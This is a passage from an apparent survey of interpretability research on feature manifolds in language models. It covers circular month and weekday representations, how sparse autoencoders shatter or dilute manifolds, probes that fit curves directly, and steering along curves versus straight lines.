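The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August", so the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. Resetting the pairs of months changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. When Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months formed a circle again. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order.

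With as many dimensions as words, the embeddings could reproduce the altered table exactly, including the zeros between months. With fewer, they can keep only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary. The seasons are one of these patterns, so having fewer dimensions helps to preserve the circle in this experiment, although it produces ringing in the twelve-month example.

### Shape and computation

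A word embedding has no layers and can't add four months to January, yet its vectors for the months form the same circle as a language model's. Finding this circle in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to calculate, as the case of GPT-2 already suggested.

A model can calculate with a circle that has a statistical origin, because later layers can learn to use whatever geometry the earlier ones provide. Interventions were needed to show that Mistral and Llama 3 8B read the weekday from the circle, since its shape alone doesn't show that later layers use it.

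Unlike with months, the model can't get the curve for character count from word associations, because no word means "42 characters since the last newline". It has to build the curve itself. The argument about capacity and resolution is therefore more convincing here than it is for months, since the model needs a precise count and has to compute it. But the argument shows only that a bent curve is a good solution, not that a model uses one.

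Measuring the faster circles in the representation of months might help separate the two explanations. Word statistics predict how large these circles should be relative to the first. If they grew well beyond the predicted size in the layers where a model has to tell neighbouring months apart, the need for resolution would be a plausible cause.

Layers can change the geometry that a word starts with. In word embeddings, "May" lies away from the circle because "may" is also a verb. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the prompt is just the name of the month, and it persists through all the layers. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet explain this.

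## How sparse autoencoders break a manifold into pieces

Sparse autoencoders helped researchers find the weekday circle and the character-count curve, but they split each one into a family of dictionary elements spread along the curve. The training objective explains much of this splitting, because many overlapping elements often give a lower loss than the few needed to span the curve's subspace.

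### Two elements or many

Two vectors span the plane of a circle, but two dictionary elements in a standard autoencoder can rebuild a whole circle around the origin only if the decoder adds a constant vector to every output. The elements' strengths can't be negative, so elements pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach only points with no negative coordinate. For a circle of radius one, the decoder adds (−1, −1), and the point at angle θ then needs strengths of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. Almost every point uses both elements, and their strengths add up to 2 on average.

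Engels and colleagues found this solution when they trained a two-element autoencoder on points from a circle. With ten elements, the constant vector shrank to nearly zero, the elements spread out around the circle, and each point activated only some of them. The elements' exact directions are arbitrary, because rotating all ten by the same angle would work equally well.

For evenly spaced elements, the table compares the loss when the two elements on either side of a point reconstruct it exactly with the loss when the nearest element alone approximates it.

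| Elements | Total strength with two active | Squared error with one active |
|---|---|---|
| 2, plus a constant vector | 2.00 | – |
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

More elements help when training penalises total strength, because the sum of two vectors that point almost the same way is nearly as long as their lengths combined. They also help when training penalises the number of active elements, because a single element soon becomes accurate enough on its own. For example, if each active element adds 0.1 to the loss, an exact reconstruction with two elements has a loss of 0.2. With ten elements to choose from, using only the nearest gives a lower average loss of 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.13. With four, using only the nearest gives an average loss of 0.28, and most points have a lower loss with two.

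### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask what it would mean for an autoencoder to represent a whole manifold well. As a working assumption, they treat an activation as a sum of points, x = m₁ + m₂ + …, where each point lies on a different manifold and only a few of the many manifolds contribute at a time. They don't claim that real networks satisfy this assumption.

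An autoencoder is said to capture a manifold if a fixed set of elements, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, reconstructs every point on it with little error. Otherwise, the elements tile the manifold in one of two ways. In shattering, each element is active on its own part of the manifold, and few pairs are active together. In dilution, several elements are active at every point, the regions where they are active overlap heavily, and the total number of elements is much larger than the embedding dimension.

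Capturing a weekday circle would take two elements that together rebuild every day. Shattering it would produce seven elements, one per day. Diluting it could spread it across thirty elements, with five active on any one day. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretability, because the geometry is preserved but no simple rule connects it to individual elements.

The limit on the number of elements is strict for autoencoders with non-negative strengths. Two elements can capture a circle around the origin only if the decoder also adds a constant vector, which it adds even when the circle is absent from the activation. Without that vector, the circle needs at least three elements, for example 120 degrees apart. A family slightly larger than the embedding dimension is therefore not evidence of fragmentation.

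### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, between any two elements in the dictionary. Suppose that a manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace, that k of the elements span exactly this subspace, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the autoencoder rebuilds the manifold's points with an error of at most λ, those k elements alone rebuild them with an error proportional to λ.

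The proof compares the autoencoder's strengths with ideal strengths that use only the k elements. The two sets decode to points at most λ apart. Since no other element closely resembles the k, the other elements can't have large strengths without noticeably changing the decoded point. Their strengths add up to at most a constant times λ/(1 − (2k − 1)μ), so removing them changes little. This bound becomes too large to be useful as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

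For a circle, k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so any two elements must be more than 70 degrees apart (counting opposite directions as the same). For a curve in six dimensions, like the character count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the limit is 1/11, or about 85 degrees. Ten elements spaced evenly around a circle fail the condition because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81. The dictionary that Engels and colleagues trained for Mistral also fails it for any k above 1, since their search found many pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

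The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder that selects elements one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is left of the activation. A trained encoder computes all strengths in one step and may select different elements. So the theorem guarantees capture under its assumptions, but gives no reason to expect training to satisfy them.

### Forty-eight synthetic manifolds

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled all 48 manifolds to the same average size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 elements on two million of these points. A TopK autoencoder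 keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero; they used values of k from 3 to 25.

The capture score measures how much of the variance in a manifold's contribution a limited set of elements can rebuild after all others are removed. The set contains the elements whose directions best explain the contribution, and their number is capped at about the manifold's embedding dimension. The score was highest with about four active elements. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of elements shared each manifold, and when many more were active, redundant elements became active at every point.

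It is puzzling that the score peaks at four active elements. The 48 manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so capturing four at once takes about ten active elements. Four are too few, so the best score must reflect partial capture.

The benchmark is also easier than a language model in two ways. The embedding dimensions add up to 126, so the manifolds could all fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping, although their random orientations make them overlap somewhat. Each manifold is either absent or present at full strength. Even so, in a similar test in *Structuring Sparsity*, a TopK autoencoder recovered only about 53 percent of the variance of individual manifolds, compared with 93 to 97 percent for methods that learn blocks of directions.

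### Five types of autoencoder on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues ran a test on real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They collected texts in which one quantity varied, such as temperature, age, the year, the day of the week or a colour given as a hex code. PCA of the activations showed smooth shapes, including a bowl-shaped surface for colours.

They first checked whether these shapes affect the model's output. For each quantity, they divided the values into ranges, averaged the activations in each range, and moved one prompt's activation in small steps along a straight line from each average to the next. They tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" for temperature and from "young" to "elderly" for age, and these probabilities changed smoothly and predictably. This is good evidence that later layers read the quantity from these dimensions, but weaker evidence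 that the model treats the points between the averages as distinct values, because small changes to an activation usually cause small changes in the output.

They then trained five types of autoencoder, each with 32,768 or 65,536 dictionary elements, on 500 million tokens. The standard type penalises the total strength of the active elements, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each element. TopK limits the number of active elements for each token, while BatchTopK limits the total across a batch of tokens. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The analysis covers only autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

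Bhalla and colleagues found that the autoencoders did not capture manifolds compactly. As they allowed more elements for each manifold, the share of variance explained kept rising and levelled off only well beyond the embedding dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. Part of the excess may arise because element strengths can't be negative, so an autoencoder might need two elements for each dimension, one for each sign. The result is an average over manifolds and autoencoder types, so it doesn't show whether some types do better than others.

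Most elements responded to limited ranges, with smooth and overlapping tuning curves like those of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Years were an exception, because many elements responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. An element for years ending in 3 covers many separate parts of the years curve, but only a single stretch of a circle with period 10, like the one that models use for numbers. Some of the apparent fragmentation may therefore be a sensible division of the year into digit and decade.

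For weekdays, different elements dominated in the regions around different days. Whether this counts as fragmentation depends on what the model stores. Gupta and colleagues found clusters that suggest it stores seven separate days, in which case one element per day is the right description.

### Regrouping elements by their activity

If a dictionary splits a manifold into many elements, researchers need a way to put them back together. The search that first found the weekday and month circles grouped elements that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group elements according to when they are active. For each activation, they set sᵢ to 1 if element i is active and to −1 if it isn't, then fit the probability of each pattern of activity as

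p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

This is the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. hᵢ accounts for how often element i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how elements i and j depend on each other when the activity of all other elements is fixed. If the coupling is positive, they tend to be active together, and if it is negative, they tend to exclude each other. If J is 0.5 and nothing else affects either element, they are about 2.7 times (e^(2 × 0.5)) as likely to be in the same state as in different states.

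Holding the other elements fixed helps remove indirect connections. For example, elements for snow and temperature may both be active in weather reports. If a third element marks weather reports, it can account for the overlap, and the coupling between the first two can be zero.

The signs of the couplings should distinguish the three cases. Elements that capture a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive. Elements that shatter it exclude one another, so their couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs, and Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group to measure the balance. The line between shattering and dilution is somewhat arbitrary because the definition allows different cut-offs. If ten elements lie along a curve, as for Haiku's character counts, and the nine neighbouring pairs have positive couplings while the other 36 pairs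 have negative ones, the average is −0.6. This counts as shattering with a cut-off of 0.5 and as dilution with a cut-off of 0.8.

An algorithm finds the groups by looking for sets of elements with strong positive or negative couplings. PCA then shows whether each set varies in only a few dimensions. On the synthetic benchmark, the groups matched the true manifolds and recovered their shapes, even where the autoencoder had not captured them. The groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active elements.

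On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four other measures:

- the cosine similarity of the elements' directions
- the probability that one element is active when the other is
- the correlation between their strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two elements are active together with what chance would predict

Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed. The test used only three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) with three elements each, and the comparison relied on plots of the similarities. The test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler conditional probability.

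Cosine similarity can fail to group elements that belong to the same manifold, because elements that capture a plane may be perpendicular and elements that tile a circle may point in opposite directions. But a test with three elements per manifold is especially hard for it, since three elements spaced evenly around a circle have cosine similarities of −0.5 and so look unrelated or opposed. With seven, neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, and a search can move from neighbour to neighbour around the circle, as the original search did for weekdays.

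The Ising method found groups of elements for temperature, colours and political bias in a BatchTopK dictionary without using labels. It also found an unexpected group that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific writing, such as measurement error. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround. Elements that respond to several things make the pattern of activity less clear, so the groups can be unreliable.

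### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain several known problems with sparse autoencoders. For example, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries. If many tilings of a manifold are equally good, as with the ten elements on a circle, different runs should produce different tilings.

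Their evidence for this is indirect. When they compared different autoencoders, the elements' directions matched poorly, but their activation strengths for points on a given manifold matched well. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any autoencoder that rebuilds the points accurately must preserve their arrangement. The autoencoders also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

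Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, so only the starting values differed. They counted an element as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary contained an element with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 percent of elements reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. With more training, the share of these unstable elements fell, then levelled off at about 8 percent.

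The unstable elements occupied a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and it was similar from run to run. A synthetic test in 32 dimensions used 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that shared a plane. The autoencoders found the 80 reliably, but an element for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Several features sharing a plane are therefore enough to make a dictionary unstable.

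It is less clear that this happens in GPT-2. The subspace of the unstable elements has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so it could contain many small manifolds, but also much other structure. The unstable elements often respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them has little effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable element comes from a shared subspace. A more direct test would be to check whether the elements for weekdays or years are less stable than other elements that are active equally often.

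The second problem is that steering a model with a single element often works poorly. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday 51.4 degrees away. Adding Tuesday's vector to Monday's gives a point only halfway between their directions and 1.8 times as far from the centre. Adding three times Tuesday's vector turns the result 39 degrees from Monday but makes it 3.7 times as long. To reach Tuesday, one also has to subtract Monday's vector.

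Experiments comparing steering along straight lines and curves support part of this explanation. In the weekday experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, following the curve worked better. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's estimate of the average of a distribution. Steering along a straight line pushed the model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them closer to it. But both studies moved activations between averages, not along single dictionary elements, so the explanation of brittle steering is plausible but still untested. A test could compare steering with one element and steering with its whole family on the same task.

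### When a larger dictionary keeps subdividing

As a dictionary grows, its new elements can represent rarer features or divide common manifolds more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes when the second use would dominate.

In this model, feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs, and the autoencoder's loss on that feature is L(nᵢ) if it has nᵢ elements. Training minimises the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ) for a fixed total number of elements. A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one element, so if all features were like this, a dictionary of N elements would represent the N most common ones. But on a manifold, each additional element can lower the loss further. Suppose that a manifold is active on 10 percent of inputs and that another element would lower its loss by 0.01, which lowers the total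 loss by 0.001. A new element for a feature that is active on 0.01 percent of inputs can lower the total by at most 0.0001, so dividing the manifold further reduces the loss at least ten times as much.

To get a general rule, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1 + α), and that the loss on every feature is proportional to n^−β. In the best allocation, one more element brings the same benefit wherever it goes, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1 + β)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

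N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times as large finds only about 25 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all others were simple, a dictionary of 100 million elements found only 3 million features.

The values of α and β in real models are unknown. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly the frequency of elements falls with their rank in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes were between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which their model doesn't allow. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives 0.07 to 0.34.

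The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. A circle took dozens of elements before the loss levelled off, and higher-dimensional hollow spheres took at least 10,000. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, β was about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem under either estimate of α.

The result changed when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they should if a vector's length encodes a feature's strength. The loss then levelled off at about two elements per dimension, one for each sign, probably because a fixed threshold can't select the same range of angles at every strength. An element that becomes active when the dot product exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side at strength 1, but 63 degrees at strength 2, and is never active at strength 0.5. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument that manifolds may not disrupt scaling in practice.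 But they tested only standard and JumpReLU autoencoders. TopK autoencoders select elements by relative activation, so doubling an activation need not change which elements are active, and narrow tiles might still reduce the loss.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of heavy tiling in real dictionaries. If many elements tile one small manifold, each should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. Few elements in Gemma Scope had such a neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 elements with a neighbour above 0.97 in cosine similarity, but in the one they examined closely, none of these neighbours was ever active. In InceptionV1, a larger share of elements had very close neighbours, though some may be duplicates.

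This check works best for low-dimensional manifolds. On a circle, neighbours reach a similarity of 0.97 once there are about 26 elements. A sphere in eight dimensions can hold 10,000 elements at least 20 degrees apart (a similarity of at most 0.94), so much of a dictionary could lie on it without any neighbours being as close as those on the circle. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders have this problem.

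Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for Haiku's character counts. The extra elements in the larger dictionaries differed by line width and did not cover shorter ranges of counts. A larger dictionary can therefore use more elements for a common quantity without dividing that quantity's curve more finely.

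## Fitting a manifold directly and steering along it

Sparse autoencoders break curves into pieces that researchers have to put back together. Researchers who already know which quantity they are looking for, and its value for each input, can skip the autoencoder and fit the curve directly.

### Learning the target along with the probe

An ordinary linear probe predicts a target chosen in advance, and with the wrong target it can miss a curved representation. If the twelve months lie on a perfect circle, the best linear probe for the numbers 1 to 12 reaches an R² of only 0.63, because the numbers jump from 12 back to 1 while December and January are neighbors on the circle. Probes for the cosine and sine of the month's angle would reach an R² of 1, but a researcher has to think of trying them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe,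 which learns such targets from the data.

The method assumes that an activation is a sum x = φ(z) + η. Here φ(z) is the point on the curve for the value z, such as a year, and η is everything else in the activation, which must be independent of z. The curve is itself a sum:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Each f is a function of the value, and each u is a vector in activation space. For a circle of months, f₁ and f₂ are the cosine and sine.

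The first stage learns the functions. It looks for a function f, probe weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The first term is the probe's error, and the second keeps its weights small. The third is the smoothness penalty, which adds up how sharply f bends, so it is zero for a straight line and large for a jagged function. Since f = 0 would be trivial to predict, f must also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. After f₁ is found, the next function is the best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. The second stage uses ordinary regression to find each u, which describes how the activation changes on average as f changes.

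The first stage has an exact solution. Modell builds f from fixed smooth bumps (cubic B-splines), each covering a short stretch of values, so only their weights β are unknown. For any β, ridge regression gives the best w, which leaves a generalised eigenvalue problem:

Mβ = νΣβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and Σ = HᵀH/n

H contains the values of the bumps for the n examples, with their averages subtracted, and S encodes the smoothness penalty. The matrix A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X contains the centred activations, turns any target into the probe's predictions of it, so I − A gives the part the probe can't predict. The eigenvalue ν is a function's total loss, so the eigenvector with the smallest ν gives f₁, the next smallest gives f₂, and so on. In practice, Modell alternates between fitting w to f and f to w, which converges to the same kind of solution and makes it easy to choose the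 penalties separately for each function.

### Years and places in Llama 2 7B

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, with two existing datasets. One has 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other has 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell gave the model names such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer. Modell fitted the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

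For release dates, the function that the probe predicted best was almost exactly the year itself, at every layer. This agrees with earlier work that found a linear direction for time, but the method also finds other functions that are linearly readable. After Modell rotated the top five functions at layer 16 to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Their test R² ranged from 0.34 to 0.44, so the probe left more than half of the variance in each unexplained. Some of this error may come from songs whose release dates the model never learned.

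For places, the best function had a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude, so neither coordinate is the easiest quantity to read from the model. When Modell rotated the top 32 functions, many of them picked out individual states. A map is intrinsically two-dimensional, but this surface seems to bend through many more dimensions.

To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell asked it for the release dates of 1,400 works from the test set, 200 per decade. Modell added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the last token of each title. Here φ(z) is the vector for a target year on a three-dimensional version of the curve. The score was the probability that the model would answer within two years of the target.

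The score peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, fell sharply after layer 15, and matched the unmodified runs from layer 20 on. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. Modell describes the interventions as "having some success", and how well they worked varied considerably with the target year.

This is evidence that the model uses the directions the probe found, but not that it needs a curve. The only comparison was with unmodified runs, so steering along a single straight direction for the year might have worked equally well. The formula for u gives φ(z) the size of the natural variation between years, so the factor of 100 makes the added vector about a hundred times as long as the one a real work from that year would contribute. The experiment therefore tests the direction of each year's vector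 at points far beyond the curve.

### A probe for every value

Another supervised approach trains one probe for each of many values, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) generalized this method in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. A feature field is a function that a network represents, such as the probability of each possible value. A linear field probe assigns a vector Ψ(z) to every value z, and the dot product of the activation with Ψ(z) gives the function's value at z.

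Yocum and colleagues prove that the shape traced by these vectors determines which functions the network can represent linearly. Modell and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why curves bend into extra dimensions. Yocum and colleagues also report evidence of feature fields with several topologies in transformers.

*The Shape of Beliefs* applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B. The input was a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations lay on one curve. When the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500, they lay on another curve, perpendicular to the first.

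In the study, a probe was trained at each layer to identify nine means, and its accuracy on new data rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. The probe vectors for neighbouring means were similar, and the vector for a mean of 350 could be estimated from those for other means. Vectors for unrelated categories, such as cats and horses, would not be expected to vary this smoothly.

A probe that separated means of 300 and 350 worked less well on pairs of means farther away, which the paper takes as a sign of curvature. This follows only if the probe's threshold is adjusted for each pair, because a threshold fixed between 300 and 350 can't separate 600 from 650 even on a straight line.

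The sum of the two curves also doesn't reproduce the surface that the activations form when both the mean and the standard deviation vary. The Manifold Probe assumes that separate concepts add, so it would have to treat the mean and standard deviation as one two-dimensional concept.

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, which uses labelled activations to test explicit hypotheses about a manifold's geometry.

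### Finding subspaces without labels

The Ising method of Bhalla and colleagues finds manifolds without labels, but only after an autoencoder has split them up. Bilinear autoencoders instead learn functions that can cover a whole subspace. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) define each latent unit as the product of two weighted sums of the activation's entries. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries instead of the entries themselves.

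Sums of such latents can describe curved shapes. On a circle around the origin, x₁² + x₂² has the same value at every angle, so a single combined latent can detect the whole circle, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder needs at least three elements. The latent shows that the circle is present but not which point on it is active, so researchers find the point by projecting the activation onto the latent's plane.

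Dooms and Gauderis trained their autoencoders on about 8 million tokens of activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. To find latents that belong together, they added a narrow layer that forces the autoencoder to combine them. They then merged the ten most strongly related latents in each group and calculated the three most important dimensions. This step uses only the autoencoder's weights, so they needed activations only to plot the points.

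They inspected about 50 candidates by eye. Most concepts looked linear, though roughly half the candidates also showed some non-linear structure. One of the clearest examples was an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compared three versions of the autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In the atomic version, each latent measures the squared length along one direction. In the composite version, each latent combines a few of these squares, and in the quadratic version it can combine any number of them. The quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version the highest.

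They conclude that multi-dimensional structure is common. But each version can represent everything the more restricted ones can, so the same ranking would be likely even on data without interesting manifolds. A comparison with random data that has the same correlations between dimensions would be more informative.

At layer 18, five dimensions described most composite latents well, while most quadratic latents used nearly all the available dimensions. Low-dimensional subspaces therefore appeared only when the design favoured them. Individual latents also varied between training runs. When autoencoders differed only in their sparsity penalty, matched latents agreed by 15 to 50 percent, while the overall subspace agreed by more than 90 percent if the penalties were similar. Unstable sparse autoencoder elements in GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. Neither bilinear study tested whether changing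 these subspaces affects the model's output.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into local regions, each with its own few directions of variation, and uses them to locate and steer concepts in language models. On a circle, a region could cover one arc, with a direction along it. The method would probably still split a long curve into pieces, but each piece would include the direction towards its neighbours.

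### Straight lines and curves

Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius one and we want to change January into June, which is 150 degrees away. As with the weekdays, the straight line between them cuts through the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre. If distance from the centre encodes strength, that midpoint represents late March or early April at about a quarter of full strength.

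The vector's angle also changes unevenly along the straight line. The first quarter of the line from January to June turns the vector by 13 degrees, less than half a month, while the middle half turns it by 124 degrees, or about four months. The output can therefore seem to jump even if the model decodes the angle correctly.

If the curve has more bends, the straight line can also leave the set of directions that represent months. Suppose the months also go around a second circle twice. January and April are on opposite sides of it, so their components in that circle's plane cancel at the midpoint, and the remaining vector isn't a weaker version of any month.

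*The Shape of Beliefs* shows a similar problem with means. In the last layer, it moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for 700. Moving them in a straight line gave predictions with a mean of 500, but their standard deviation was much larger than 100. Following a fitted curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

Averaging the logits of two normal distributions with the same width gives another normal distribution of that width, centered halfway between them. The broadening must therefore come from the rescaling before the output, or from predictions that aren't exactly normal.

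A broad prediction can be a reasonable response to changing evidence. When the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted distribution first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering along the curve is better for changing the mean alone, but leaving the curve can also represent uncertainty.

The same study tried steering with probe vectors. Moving along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 broadened the predictions too. Following the whole family of probes kept the width nearly constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

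Besides weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues tested letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For letters, the steered outputs were a distance of 2.42 from the model's natural outputs when steering followed the curve and 6.95 when it followed straight lines. For ages, the distances were 5.21 and 13.49. Across all four tasks, steering along straight lines produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times as far from natural ones as steering along the curve did.

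They then worked in reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of natural outputs, such as probabilities shifting from Thursday to Sunday, and searching for activations that would produce it. The last two columns of the table show how closely the resulting path and a straight line each matched the fitted activation curve (R²). The first two show how strongly distances between activations correlate with distances between outputs.

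| Quantity | Distance along curve | Straight distance | Path found by search | Straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search is stronger evidence than the forward test, because it could have found other activations with the same outputs. The forward test favours the curve because the curve is built to pass through the average activation for every value on the way, such as Tuesday and Wednesday between Monday and Thursday. A path of short straight lines through the same averages would have this advantage too, so comparing the curve with one long straight line doesn't show how much the smooth bending matters.

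Steering along a fitted manifold also works better than steering in a straight line when the manifold is two-dimensional. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk through words arranged on a 5 × 5 grid. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted column and left the row almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse, whereas steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

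They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car driving up a hill. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering in a straight line produced blurred cars before a sudden jump to the end position. Distance along the curve had a 0.99 correlation with distance between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance. But they calculated these outputs from distances between activations, so part of the agreement is built in, and the images are better evidence.

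### Smooth curves in noise

All the supervised methods need labelled values, and most also need information about how the values are arranged. Wurgaft and colleagues, who knew in advance that Sunday comes before Monday, acknowledge this limit. For a concept such as flattery, it is unclear what the coordinates should be.

Flexible methods can also find smooth curves where there are none. Suppose we gave the Manifold Probe only 1,000 works and replaced their activations with random numbers. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear map could fit any function of the year perfectly on those works. With almost no penalty on the weights, the smoothness penalty alone would determine the functions. The first would be a straight line, the next would bend once, and later ones would oscillate faster. Plotted together, they would look much like a genuine time curve.

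Testing on new examples guards against this, because the random curve would have a test R² of about zero or less. Even with the almost 15,000 works in Modell's training set, an unpenalised probe would explain about 28 percent of the variance in random activations on the training data. Modell therefore reports R² on the test set and recommends tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, or reducing the dimensions with PCA first.

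The same years appear in both halves of a random split, so it does not test whether the curve is accurate between the years used to fit it. A stricter test would leave out every work from certain years, as Kantamneni and Tegmark held out some numbers when they fitted their helix. Their other control, shuffling the labels, is especially important for flexible fits such as the circular probe for weekdays.

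Neither control removes quantities that vary with the labels. If rap songs appear in the data only after 1980, the direction for rap can become part of the time curve, which violates the assumption that everything else is independent of the year. New songs from the same dataset would have the same problem, but fitting the curve on songs and testing it on films and books would help.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting a curve to natural activations helps rule out degenerate solutions, where a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable in a network. This keeps the curve near activations that the model produces, but the curve could still be mislabelled or confounded. A useful control for steering would be vectors of the same length from a curve fitted to shuffled year labels. If the real curve moved answers to the intended year more often than the shuffled one, the difference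 would have to come from the year labels.

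## Direction, subspace or manifold as the basic unit of a feature

We can describe the same weekday activations in a language model as seven directions, one plane, or a closed curve with the days marked on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that there is no accepted theory of how models organise meaning and lists further candidates such as frames, which represent a word made of several tokens as an ordered set of vectors.

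A useful unit should help researchers predict the effect of changing an activation and shorten the description of the model. Ideally, they could also find it without knowing the concept in advance, and use it to decide whether two things are one feature or two. The weekday circle is a good case for comparing directions, subspaces and manifolds because many experiments have examined it.

### Rays, subspaces and shapes

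In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah explains that a feature manifold can be treated as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, because each point on it has its own ray. Probes and steering vectors for a single value still work under this reading, but there is no basis for picking out some of the rays as the real features. Olah did not settle on this reading, and wrote that he was "not at all confident" that any of his definitions would last.

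A successful linear probe is weaker evidence that a feature is a single direction than it seems, because a probe can accurately predict a quantity even if its values lie on a curve. This was the case for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

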